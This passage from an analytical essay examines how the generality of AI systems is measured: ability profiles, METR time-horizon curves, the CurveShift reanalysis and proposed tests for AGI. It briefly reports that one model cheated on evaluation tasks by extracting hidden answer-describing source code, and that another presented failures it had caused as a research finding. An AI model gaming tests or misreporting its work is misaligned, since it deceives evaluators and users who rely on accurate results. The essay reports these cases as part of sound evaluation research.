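The selection of items may also have made prediction easier. At the last stage, the researchers removed about 12 per cent of the remaining items because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Someone using a model for everyday work will meet many such cases.

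### Predicting from the profile itself

The random forest does not use the ability profile at all. It learns from thousands of the model's past successes and failures how each combination of demands affects the result. To test whether the 18 abilities are enough, Zhou and colleagues tried a simple formula. For each scale, it converts the difference between the model's ability a and the item's demand d into a probability:

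p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

A demand equal to the ability gives a probability of 0.5, and a demand two levels higher gives 0.12. The formula then combines the 18 probabilities and a value for how easy the answer is to guess into one prediction. The best version takes the fourth root of each of these 19 values, averages the roots, and raises the average to the fourth power. This gives low values more influence than an ordinary average would.

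This formula had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the random forest on familiar tasks. That is a good result for a formula that uses 18 numbers per model. Two other ways of classifying questions gave 0.70 and 0.67 with the same formula. But the typical gap between predicted and actual success was 11 percentage points.

One reason for the gap is that a single serious weakness only slightly lowers the formula's predicted chance of success. Suppose a model easily meets 17 of the 18 demands of an open-ended question, but the remaining demand is two levels above its ability. The formula predicts a 73 per cent chance of success, compared with 81 per cent if the model easily met all 18 demands. This conflicts with how Zhou and colleagues explain profiles elsewhere. In one illustration, they predict that a model with four abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will fail an item with demands of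 0, 4, 1 and 0 because its second ability is too low.

Their explanation is more plausible when every demand is essential. A model that lacks knowledge of a drug's effects cannot make up for it with strong arithmetic. In other cases one ability can replace another. For example, a model can use reasoning to derive a formula it hasn't memorized. A profile lists the abilities but not which ones can replace others. The random forest can learn some of this from the data.

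### What a single generality value leaves out

The agent in the earlier example has levels of 8 in vocabulary, 6 in arithmetic, 4 in map reading and 2 in music. An agent with these levels in reverse order, from 2 in vocabulary to 8 in music, has the same capability and spread. Someone who needs help with music at difficulty 6 can tell only from the profiles that the second agent is the better choice.

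The calculation also works in reverse, from a profile to a generality value, and Zhou and colleagues mention that their profiles could be used this way. If a test has equal numbers of items from each scale at every difficulty, the relation for pooled curves applies too. The squared overall spread is the average squared spread within the scales plus the variance of the abilities.

In the example, the agent's success drops abruptly in every subject, so the whole spread of 2.24 comes from differences between subjects. If its success in each subject had a spread of 1, the overall spread would rise to √(1 + 5), or 2.45. A user who saw the spread within subjects and the spread between them reported separately would know whether to check a task's subject or to expect surprises within every subject.

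A generality value calculated this way depends on the list of scales. Suppose a model has an ability of 5 in reasoning and 2 in social knowledge, and its success drops abruptly on both scales. With one scale for each, its spread is 1.5. If the researcher splits reasoning into three scales and the model has an ability of 5 on each, the spread falls to 1.3, and the model appears more general although it hasn't changed. The list used by Zhou and colleagues has three scales for monitoring one's own thinking and only one for spatial reasoning, so uneven abilities in the first area would affect the value more.

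This problem affects the individual abilities less. They don't depend on which other models take the test, an advantage over the general factor and item response theory, but they do depend on which items and scales are used. For instance, adding a scale for visual imagination would remove from each existing curve every item that demands more imagination than the ability that curve measures. If the model usually fails those items, its other measured abilities will rise.

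## Reading generality from success against human working time

Zhou and colleagues' method needs 18 ratings for every item. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses one number, the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. METR presents it as a measure of capability and does not claim that it measures generality. But success plotted against human working time is an agent characteristic curve, so its steepness also gives information about generality.

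### The curve behind the time horizon

The 2025 study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from four file names, takes a person about 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. For most tasks, the researchers timed skilled professionals and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. They ran each AI agent about eight times per task, counted each run as a pass or a fail, and fitted a logistic curve. With time in doublings, the curve is

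p = 1 / (1 + e^(β(log₂ t − log₂ h₅₀)))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h₅₀ is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with each doubling of t. The 80% horizon, h₈₀, is the time at which the same curve crosses 80%. Kwa and colleagues compare the method to item response theory, except that their method estimates difficulty from people's times instead of the agents' results.

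### From two horizons to a spread

METR publishes both horizons for many models, and together they determine the slope. At 80 per cent success, the exponential term in the formula must equal 1/4, so β × log₂(h₅₀/h₈₀) is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.386. The spread of a logistic curve is π/√3, or 1.814, divided by its slope. Hence

β = 1.386 / log₂(h₅₀/h₈₀)

S = 1.814 / β

If the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon, the two are 2 doublings apart, so the slope is 0.69 and the spread is 2.6 doublings. Capability is the 50% horizon, counted in doublings from the start of the scale. A horizon of 12 hours is 15.4 doublings above one second. Starting the scale at a tenth of a second would add 3.3 doublings to capability but leave the spread unchanged.

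The table applies these formulas to horizons that METR has published for its current set of tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope | Spread, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 37 s | 0.51 | 3.5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 24 min | 0.59 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min | 0.51 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.41 | 4.4 |
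| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.71 | 2.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | probably at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at most 0.59 | at least 3.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. According to the fitted curves, Gemini would complete 86 per cent of one-hour tasks and Claude 81 per cent, while on 24-hour tasks Claude would complete 40 per cent and Gemini 19 per cent. Gemini would therefore be the better choice for someone who wants to delegate short tasks without checking them, and Claude for someone hoping for an occasional success on a long one.

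However, the difference between two models' slopes may be mostly noise. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared ways of fitting METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting each curve to some of the tasks and testing its predictions on the rest. Giving all systems the same slope predicted better than giving each its own on 11 of 12 measures. A shared slope can predict better because individual slopes are hard to estimate from so few tasks, so this result doesn't prove that all the systems are equally general. But it does make the spreads of 4.4 and 2.6 weak evidence that Gemini is more general than Claude. The trend in fitted slopes across companies is also uncertain. According to a forum discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, it was not statistically significant until the analysis included Claude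 Opus 4.5.

For the strongest models, even the 50% horizon is in doubt, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in June 2026, was also hard to measure because it cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) put its 50% horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating attempts count as failures, 71 hours if they are discarded, and over 270 hours if they count as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. Even the first has a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours, a range of three doublings, which is about as wide as the gap between the two horizons used to calculate the slope.

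*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later update from METR, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure alone is not enough to estimate generality. For example, with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the spread would be 2.6 doublings if the 80% horizon were 10 hours and 4.3 if it were 4 hours.

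### What the spread contains

Repeated runs can separate noise from specialisation. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on each mixed task, the variance at this level would be 0.25, with 0.08 from noise and 0.17 from specialisation.

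Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If each run were an independent draw at the success rate the fitted curve predicts, about 60 per cent of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures. The actual figure was 83 per cent.

Many of the consistent failures fall on tasks that are hard for AI systems in general, so these failures do not show that each system has its own speciality. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete, and note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for AI. The tasks that are hard for AI in general flatten every system's curve, because the scale places them among tasks that are easier for AI. As with the rats in the odour span task, part of the spread comes from the scale rather than the agent.

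Errors in the human times can flatten the curves as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole curve on a logarithmic scale without flattening it. But errors that differ between tasks can flatten it, because they mix easy and hard tasks together. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI on repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. Times from the two groups would therefore differ by 2.3 doublings for some tasks and 4.2 for others.

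The tasks also cover a narrow range of work for a measure of generality. METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do all the intellectual work a person can do in two hours, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose a model has a spread of 3.5 doublings in each of two fields, but its 50% horizon is a thousand times longer in one than in the other. On a test drawn equally from both fields, its overall spread would be 6.1 doublings, and most of the variance would come from the difference between the fields, which a test of only one field would not measure.

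### Hours or doublings

All these spreads are measured in doublings. Measuring them in plain units, here hours, can reverse a conclusion about generality, as with the two rats earlier. A simple model of failure shows how.

Suppose an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task that would take a person an hour. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit this pattern, with each AI agent having its own half-life. The success curve is

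ψ(t) = e^(−t/τ)

where the time constant τ is the half-life divided by 0.693. On an axis of plain hours, the area under this curve is τ and its first moment, M, is τ². So

Ψ = τ

S = √(2τ² − τ²) = τ

Γ = 1/τ

An agent with a half-life of 1 hour has a capability and a spread of 1.44 hours each. If its failure rate falls to an eighth, its half-life becomes 8 hours, and both values rise to 11.5 hours. Its generality drops from 0.69 to 0.087, even though it now does better on tasks of every length and still fails in the same way. Generality also drops when normalised, with γ (calculated without the root) falling from 0.99 to 0.87 on a scale that ends at 100 hours.

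On an axis of doublings, the same improvement moves the curve three units to the right without changing its shape. The spread is 1.85 doublings for any half-life. Any agent that improves by making fewer mistakes therefore becomes less general when working time is measured in hours, but its generality doesn't change when working time is measured in doublings.

The hourly axis has a further problem with METR's curves. They are logistic in doublings of task length, so they fall very slowly when plotted in hours. For tasks much longer than the 50% horizon, success is roughly (h₅₀/t)ᵏ, where k is 1.386 divided by the natural logarithm of h₅₀/h₈₀. The area under this tail is finite only if k is greater than 1, which requires the 50% horizon to be less than four times the 80% horizon. Of the models in the table, only Gemini 3.1 Pro meets that condition. Its capability would be about 280 hours, almost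 50 times its 50% horizon, and its spread would still be infinite, since a finite spread requires h₅₀/h₈₀ to be less than two. These absurd values come from extending the fitted curve far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

Under the constant-failure model, an agent's 50% horizon is 3.1 times its 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of 4 to 6, and the table has one above 10. An agent that fails often on some kinds of task and rarely on others will have a ratio above 3.1, because its successes on long tasks come mostly from the kinds it is good at. The higher ratios therefore fit the consistent successes and failures described above better than they fit a single failure rate for every kind of task.

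The choice between hours and doublings depends on which tracks difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by estimating how hard each task was for the AI systems and fitting a smooth rising curve that converts human time into difficulty. Outside the range from 2 to 30 minutes, difficulty rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of human time, which supports the logarithmic axis. Within that range, difficulty barely rose, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

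The flat stretch can make a system look less general than it is. Suppose a system completes every task shorter than 2 minutes, half of those between 2 and 30 minutes, and none longer than that. Its spread is 1.95 doublings. If all the tasks in the middle range are equally difficult, they belong at a single point on the scale, and the spread is zero. This matters most for older systems such as GPT-4, whose success falls off in that range.

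The evidence for doublings is limited because the difficulties come from AI results and could change with a different set of systems. They also cover only tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect in advance that longer tasks will follow the same line. *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*, a forum comment on METR's results, points out that some models did better on tasks of 8 to 16 hours than on tasks of 2 to 4 hours. As with the ability profiles, the fitted curve hides such a rise, so the two published horizons cannot reflect it.

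### Whether newer models gain most on hard tasks

METR's results appear to show that the shape of the curve changes as models improve, which matters if generality depends on that shape. Before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, success rose fastest on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes and hardly rose on tasks longer than 4 hours. Afterwards, it rose fastest on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes and began to rise quickly on tasks longer than 4 hours.

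*CurveShift* (Meng, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether the curve must change shape to produce this pattern. It uses the simplest item response model, in which a rise in ability moves the whole curve right without changing its slope. The table shows how fast success rates rose, in percentage points per year, and what the model predicts for the later period.

| Human time for the task | Before September 2024 | After September 2024 | After, as predicted from one rising ability |
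|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 to 4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31.3 |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 28.7 |
| 15 to 60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 38.8 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 25.6 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 12.9 |

A single rising ability reproduces most of the apparent shift, including where progress is fastest, because success rates cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. In this model, ability and difficulty are measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A one-logit increase in ability raises a success rate from 2 to 5 per cent, from 38 to 62 per cent, or from 95 to 98 per cent. The success rate therefore rises most on tasks that a system completes about half the time, and those tasks get harder as the system improves.

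Two differences from the model's predictions remain. Success on the longest tasks rose by 8 points a year more than predicted, which Meng and colleagues single out for further study. The larger difference is on tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, where success rose by 14 points a year less than predicted. Both differences would make the curve flatter than predicted.

METR's data cannot show whether the extra gain on long tasks came from the language models, the software around them or the combination. In an AI agent, this software gives the model tools, feeds back results and keeps it working through many steps. Developers improve the software along with the models, and testers have almost never run newer models with the older software. When Meng and colleagues restricted their analysis of the longest METR tasks to one software setup used in both periods, only one later model was left, and it was not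 a reasoning model.

To remove the software from the comparison, they used LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems that models answer directly with code. The data cover 66 models and 1,055 problems. By the contests' difficulty labels, which do not depend on AI results, 322 of the problems are easy, 383 medium and 350 hard. Across all models, the success rates were 83 per cent on easy problems, 45 per cent on medium and 18 per cent on hard.

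Meng and colleagues estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems only and kept that value fixed. They then fitted the results on the hard problems:

logit(p) = α · ability + c + δ · later

Here c accounts for the difficulty of each hard problem, and "later" is 1 for models released after the first reasoning model and 0 for earlier ones. α sets how strongly success on hard problems depends on ability. The researchers wanted to estimate δ, the extra success of later models on hard problems beyond what their results on easier problems predict. They could not estimate α and δ reliably together, because either could explain the same results, so they tried several values of α and used the most cautious, which treats ability as equally important for hard and easier problems.

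With that value of α, δ was 0.40 logits, enough to raise a success rate of 18 per cent to about 25 per cent. The 95 per cent interval was 0.16 to 0.67 allowing for the choice of problems, and 0.09 to 0.60 allowing for the choice of models. The value of α that fitted the data best, 0.83, gave a larger effect of 0.74 logits. The effect would vanish if α were about 1.22.

The effect is less certain across developers. An interval that allows for the choice of model family includes zero, though there were only 11 families. Leaving out OpenAI's models lowers the estimate from 0.45 to 0.15, before a small correction for bias. Later models still showed a gain over earlier ones in the same family, but outside OpenAI the gain was weak and its interval included zero. The strongest reasoning models account for much of the result.

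On the 2021 measure, a gain confined to hard problems raises capability and lowers generality. A rough illustration puts easy, medium and hard problems in three bins of equal width, although the labels only rank them. With success rates of 83, 45 and 18 per cent, capability is 1.46 and the spread is 0.97. Raising the last rate to 25 per cent increases capability to 1.53 and the spread to 1.04. If a general rise in ability had produced the same capability, the rates would be about 85, 48 and 20 per cent and the spread would be 0.98, so confining the gain to hard problems lowers generality only slightly.

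Meng and colleagues limit their result to competitive programming. Contest problems are fully specified, short and easy to check automatically, which may suit models that can spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. The later period also brought larger models and other changes, so the study cannot show that reasoning training alone caused the gain. An attempt to repeat the analysis with mathematics contests failed because at most two earlier models had taken each contest. For long tasks that an agent carries out on its own, the effects of the model and the software have still not been separated. Testers can no longer separate them by running the best earlier models with newer software, because developers have withdrawn those models.

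## Judging generality as a criterion for general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as people can, but researchers have not agreed on a test for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that someone at the company had declared that AGI was here. That November, Mollick (2026) called a newer Anthropic model "almost" AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*.

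Hernández-Orallo and colleagues treat generality as a property that individual systems have to varying degrees, and hope that measuring it will make the definition of AGI more objective. Researchers could then ask how general and how capable a system is, rather than whether it is AGI. *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, outlines a related project on whether AI progress could be understood as growth in breadth rather than, as is usual, an explosion in performance.

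McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, gives two reasons to prefer a scale. Many proposed AGI tests set one task, such as making a coffee or starting a successful business, and the system passes or fails. Such a test can't rank two systems that both fail, and success at one task doesn't show that a system could do others. (McPherson puts Nilsson's employment test in this group too, although its result is a percentage of human jobs.)

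### What a test would have to fix

Degrees of generality are enough to compare systems, but a law or contract that takes effect when AGI arrives requires a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is AGI. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that better evidence about AI cannot settle such cases until someone chooses a definition. The 2021 paper gives no threshold for general AI, so anyone using its measures as a criterion would have to make five choices.

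| What to fix | One possible choice |
|---|---|
| Task population | Intellectual work that people do on a computer, with a set share for each field and tasks from trivial to unsolved |
| Difficulty scale | The share of adults who can do the task |
| Human reference group | Adults with a university degree, each tested in every field |
| Capability bar | The median capability in that group |
| Generality bar | The median spread in that group |

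A system would pass if its capability was at least as high as the group's and its spread was no larger. Spread is a safer measure here than normalised generality, because normalised generality changes with the length of the scale.

The threshold depends heavily on the reference group. Aguilera Briones points out that the median adult, the well-educated adult, the expert and the whole human population all give different thresholds. Some tests use a single person as the reference. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare an AI agent's work on each freelance project with a paid professional's version.

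Comparing AI with a different expert in each field sets a standard that no single person meets. If five professionals from different fields each reach difficulty 10 in their own field and difficulty 4 in the other four fields, each has a capability of 5.2 and a spread of 2.4. A machine that had to match the best of them in every field would need a capability of 10 and a spread of zero.

Separate bars for capability and generality can also fail a machine that does better than a person in every subject. Suppose the person solves everything up to difficulty 7 in half of the subjects and up to 5 in the rest, while the machine reaches 13 and 7 in the same subjects. The machine's larger lead in the first half makes its spread 3, compared with the person's 1, so it fails the generality bar.

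One remedy is to end the scale at difficulty 7, the highest level the person reaches. The machine then has a spread of zero and passes. Ending a test early normally hides an agent's failures on hard tasks, but failures on tasks beyond human ability don't affect whether a machine matches people. On this shorter scale, a system with nearly the maximum capability must also be general, because it has few failures. The capability and generality requirements then become almost the same, since both require success on nearly everything up to the human level. The generality value still helps show whether systems that fall short fail mainly on the hardest tasks.

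### The case for the criterion

An evaluator can apply the criterion to a single new system, as long as the difficulty values come from the tasks or from people. By contrast, defining AGI by positive correlations between tests requires a collection of systems, and whether one system counts as AGI depends on which others are in the collection.

The criterion also counts failures on easy tasks heavily. Suppose one agent solves everything up to difficulty 8, and another solves everything between 2 and 10 but nothing below 2. Both have a capability of 8, but the first has a spread of zero and the second has a spread of 5.7. A system that could write a proof but not copy a telephone number would resemble the second agent, and people would hesitate to call it general.

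The criterion doesn't require success on every possible task. Some theorists define intelligence as expected performance over all tasks that a computer could carry out, which requires choosing a probability for each task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose starting from difficulty instead and giving more weight to tasks that need fewer resources.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate the advantage with a simple learning program that has an average success rate of 0.28 and a capability of 3.32. If an evaluator kept adding tasks far too hard for it, its average would approach zero, while its capability would stay the same.

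### Trivial agents and narrow tests

An assistant that could do every task that takes a person less than ten seconds, and nothing else, would be perfectly general. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept this consequence. One of their reasons for separating generality from capability was to allow for a general system that is not very intelligent, such as an assistant that can do a wide range of things, but only simple ones.

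That is reasonable for a measure, but a criterion for AGI must also set a minimum capability. An agent that fails every task has a spread of zero too, so a machine that does nothing would pass a test of generality alone. Multiplying capability by generality doesn't solve the problem, because the ten-second assistant's generality is infinite and so is the product.

A more serious problem is that a system can be perfectly general on a narrow test. A pocket calculator can be perfectly general on a test of multiplication, because the formula has no term for the variety of the tasks, and breadth depends only on which items are chosen. Burden and Hernández-Orallo concede that their approach does not capture success across "wildly different areas of problem-space". They first describe generality as the number and types of domains a system can handle, then use the slope of the success curve for the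 rest of the paper. These are different properties, and a steep slope is evidence of breadth only if the test covers many domains.

A broad test does not entirely solve the problem. The table shows an agent that solves every item in some subjects and none in the others. The test ends at difficulty 10 and has equal numbers of items from each subject at every difficulty.

| Share of subjects the agent can do | Capability | Spread | Generality (Γ) |
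|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0 | Infinite |
| 90% | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The agent that can do one subject in a hundred has three times the generality of the one that can do ninety. The one-subject agent fails almost everything, so its results are nearly as uniform as those of a machine that does nothing. Normalised generality doesn't help, because it is zero in every row except the first. Only capability separates these agents correctly, so the minimum capability required has to be high enough to exclude specialists as well as trivial agents.

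The test also has to include the subjects an agent cannot do. If an agent fails every task in a subject that makes up 2 per cent of the task population, a random sample of 50 tasks has a 36 per cent chance of missing that subject. With 150 tasks, the chance is 5 per cent.

The 2021 measure has the advantage that an evaluator can calculate it without dividing tasks into domains, but choosing a fair sample of tasks still requires some view of what the domains are. Aguilera Briones suggests that a definition should either fix its domains before anyone sees the results or require success under conditions for which the system was not prepared. Without such a rule, a developer could choose the tasks after finding out what its model does well.

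### Changing the scale, and learning new tasks

Whether an agent counts as general also depends on the difficulty scale. Measuring difficulty in doublings instead of hours can reverse a comparison of two agents, and a scale that puts tasks in a different order can make a specialist count as a generalist. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say that a general system would have "a strong bias in favour of easy problems", but a problem that is easy for a person may be hard for a machine.

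A scale of difficulty for humans suits a criterion that compares machines with people, because those who use the criterion judge difficulty by human standards. The evaluator should choose the scale before the test and check the result on a second reasonable scale. If the system passes on one scale and fails on the other, the evaluator should report that its generality is undecided.

Another objection is that success on skills a system already has does not show how well it learns. A system that has memorised many answers can have the same success curve as one that worked them out. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tested only existing skills, though they say the measures could also apply to learning. Each task would then involve acquiring a skill, and its difficulty would depend on how much help the agent gets. An easy task might provide the full rules of a card game and ten sample rounds, while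 a harder one might provide only the rounds.

They acknowledge that some skills depend on others, which complicates the measurement. For example, an animal can't learn to find food before it can recognise food. Difficulty then becomes a network of prerequisites, and it is not clear how to place a network on the single axis that capability and spread require.

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill on new tasks. Aguilera Briones reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24 per cent of the private problems in the second version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 per cent on the third version and took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of its levels.

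This is strong evidence that a model can learn unfamiliar puzzle environments, but it doesn't show whether the model can learn other things. A test of learning can be as narrow as a test of multiplication. MindStudio reports that the benchmark's team cautioned against treating a near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

Testing agents on newly released games is another way to reduce the role of memorised knowledge. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17 per cent of its runs at the hardest setting of *Slay the Spire*, a card game released nearly a decade ago, and 35 per cent at the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win about 95 per cent of runs there and 85 per cent in the original. Without a common difficulty scale, the two rates cannot show how much prior knowledge of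 the first game helped.

### The argument for generality instead of intelligence

Dhar and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate language models by their generality and stop trying to measure intelligence. Of the three assumptions they identify behind intelligence tests for AI, they keep only generality, the aim of building systems that do many tasks. They reject stability, the assumption that a fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism, the belief that intelligence is a real property that explains success.

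Part of their evidence is that models' results on ARC-AGI follow a different pattern from results on LMArena, where people choose between models' answers, and on practical tasks such as extracting information from text. If a test doesn't predict how well models do useful work, calling it a test of intelligence is a poor reason to rely on it. Like Kovacs and Conway, they point out that correlated scores do not prove that a single capacity exists.

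This supports measuring breadth directly. An evaluator can record which tasks a system does, and how hard they are, without deciding what intelligence is. But there is a much weaker argument that generality is the only assumption an evaluator needs.

Dhar and colleagues give the example of three engineers who build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all three sports and succeeds. The second prepares only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the demands of the sports are incompatible. The example is circular. If the demands are incompatible, the first robot should fail too, because it also has to learn all three sports.

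Dhar and colleagues' argument against fixed tasks is also incomplete. They define generality as average performance over an environment, which is a collection of tasks with a probability for each. An evaluator has to specify that collection and keep it the same to compare this year's models with last year's. Dhar and colleagues are right that benchmarks become outdated, but replacing the tasks changes what the average measures.

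They then reject averages altogether, because two systems with the same average can fail on different tasks. They use a spread instead, but their formula for it is wrong. They say that arranging tasks by difficulty keeps the result stable when the mix of tasks changes. This is true if only the number of tasks at each difficulty changes. But if the subjects of the specialist in the table above make up 50 per cent of the test instead of 90, its capability falls from 9 to 5 on the same difficulty scale.

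Their mathematical argument also overstates how quickly testing several tasks reduces error. In their final formula, the error shrinks with the total number of questions, but adding questions to the same few tasks doesn't reduce the error that comes from sampling so few tasks. If a model succeeds completely on half of all tasks and fails completely on the rest, its average over ten random tasks has a standard error of 0.16, however many questions each task contains. If the error shrank with the total number of questions, it would be about 0.0002 with a million questions per task. The mistake matters most for specialists, which a test of generality is supposed to detect.

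Dhar and colleagues also say that intelligence adds nothing practical to evaluation. That may be true of a single intelligence score, but estimates of hidden abilities can be useful. The 18-ability profiles described earlier predicted success on individual questions fairly well, which a generality value alone cannot do. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues claim, more modestly, that their measure does not replace the idea of a broad mental capacity.

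### Other definitions of AGI

Two well-known definitions also treat AGI as more than pass or fail. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", as Aguilera Briones describes it, is a grid with performance on one axis, rising from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman", and whether the system is narrow or general on the other. A 2025 definition with 33 authors requires a system to match a well-educated adult across ten domains of ability, taken from a theory of human intelligence.

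| Approach | Breadth | Difficulty | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and generality | Depends on the mix of tasks | The axis of the success curve | None until the evaluator adds one |
| Levels of AGI | A separate axis | Enters through comparison with people | Percentiles |
| Ten human abilities | Ten domains chosen in advance | Depends on the items in each domain | A well-educated adult |

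The grid is closer to the 2021 measure than it looks. Suppose every task is pass or fail, and difficulty is the share of people in the reference group who fail it. A system that matches the median person on every task must solve all tasks that most of the group can solve, and may fail the rest. It is therefore perfectly general, at least up to the difficulty where half the group fails. The two differ on systems that don't fit a cell of the grid, because the 2021 measure's spread would show how uneven those systems are, which a level on the grid would not.

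Using all ten domains prevents a developer from choosing a narrow test that leaves out its model's weak subjects, but an average over them would hide unevenness. A system could score 60 per cent by getting 60 per cent in every domain, or by getting full marks in six and zero in four. If each domain's tasks are distributed evenly from difficulty 0 to 10 and the system's success drops abruptly in each, its capability is 6 in both cases, but its spread is zero in the first and 4.9 in the second. Combining the ten domains with a difficulty scale would therefore give a better test than either alone.

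Aguilera Briones rates definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria, including whether competent judges could agree on the result and whether the threshold keeps its meaning over time. The grid gets a high rating for breadth but a partial one for its test, because its designers describe what a set of benchmarks should be like without supplying one. The ten-ability definition gets high ratings for its test, its breadth and its human standard. These ratings are one person's judgment of how well a definition could settle public disputes, not of whether it is true.

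The 2021 measure alone would do badly on the same criteria. It has an exact formula, but no fixed tasks and no human standard. It also does not specify whether a system must set its own goals or may rely on a person's instructions, which Aguilera Briones thinks a definition should state. Making the five choices would address most of these gaps, though somebody would still have to decide who may change them. A developer that both chose the tasks and announced the result would have an interest in what that result was.

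Mollick counts an AI as AGI if it equals most experts on "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". "Most experts" sets how capable the AI must be, and "most intellectual tasks" sets how general it must be. Read literally, the definition allows an AI to fail completely at nearly half of the tasks, including the easy ones.

### Reading the systems of late 2026

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra helped solve long-open problems in mathematics and scored 98 per cent on the highest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six leading models did any task from the research group Epoch AI's own work to the standard the group expects of its employees.

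The six models included the two at the top of Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 on it. GPT-6.2 Astra has about the same score, but it averaged 65 per cent in Hong's test, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. Models with nearly equal benchmark results can therefore differ a good deal at work.

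Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that, in an earlier round of the same project, the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Among the failures, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer produced a simple one. GPT-6 Astra gave the models in an experiment too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models.

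The evidence suggests that these systems are specialists that can do hard tasks but fail easy ones. However, several features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about generality.

Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. That makes sense for tracking what remains to be automated, but it removes successes from the easy end of the curve. If researchers remove tasks once a model can do them, the finding that no model passed any task partly reflects that selection.

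Whether a model passes a task also depends on the reference group. Hong found that two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but not an employee's. Those models would have passed that task if the reference group were contractors.

Scoring the November results as pass or fail would also give each model a row of zeros, and so zero capability and infinite generality. Partial scores contain more information, but Hong and colleagues warn that meeting 65 per cent of the requirements does not mean a model is 65 per cent of the way to automation, because it may have met mostly the easier ones. They found, for example, that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments.

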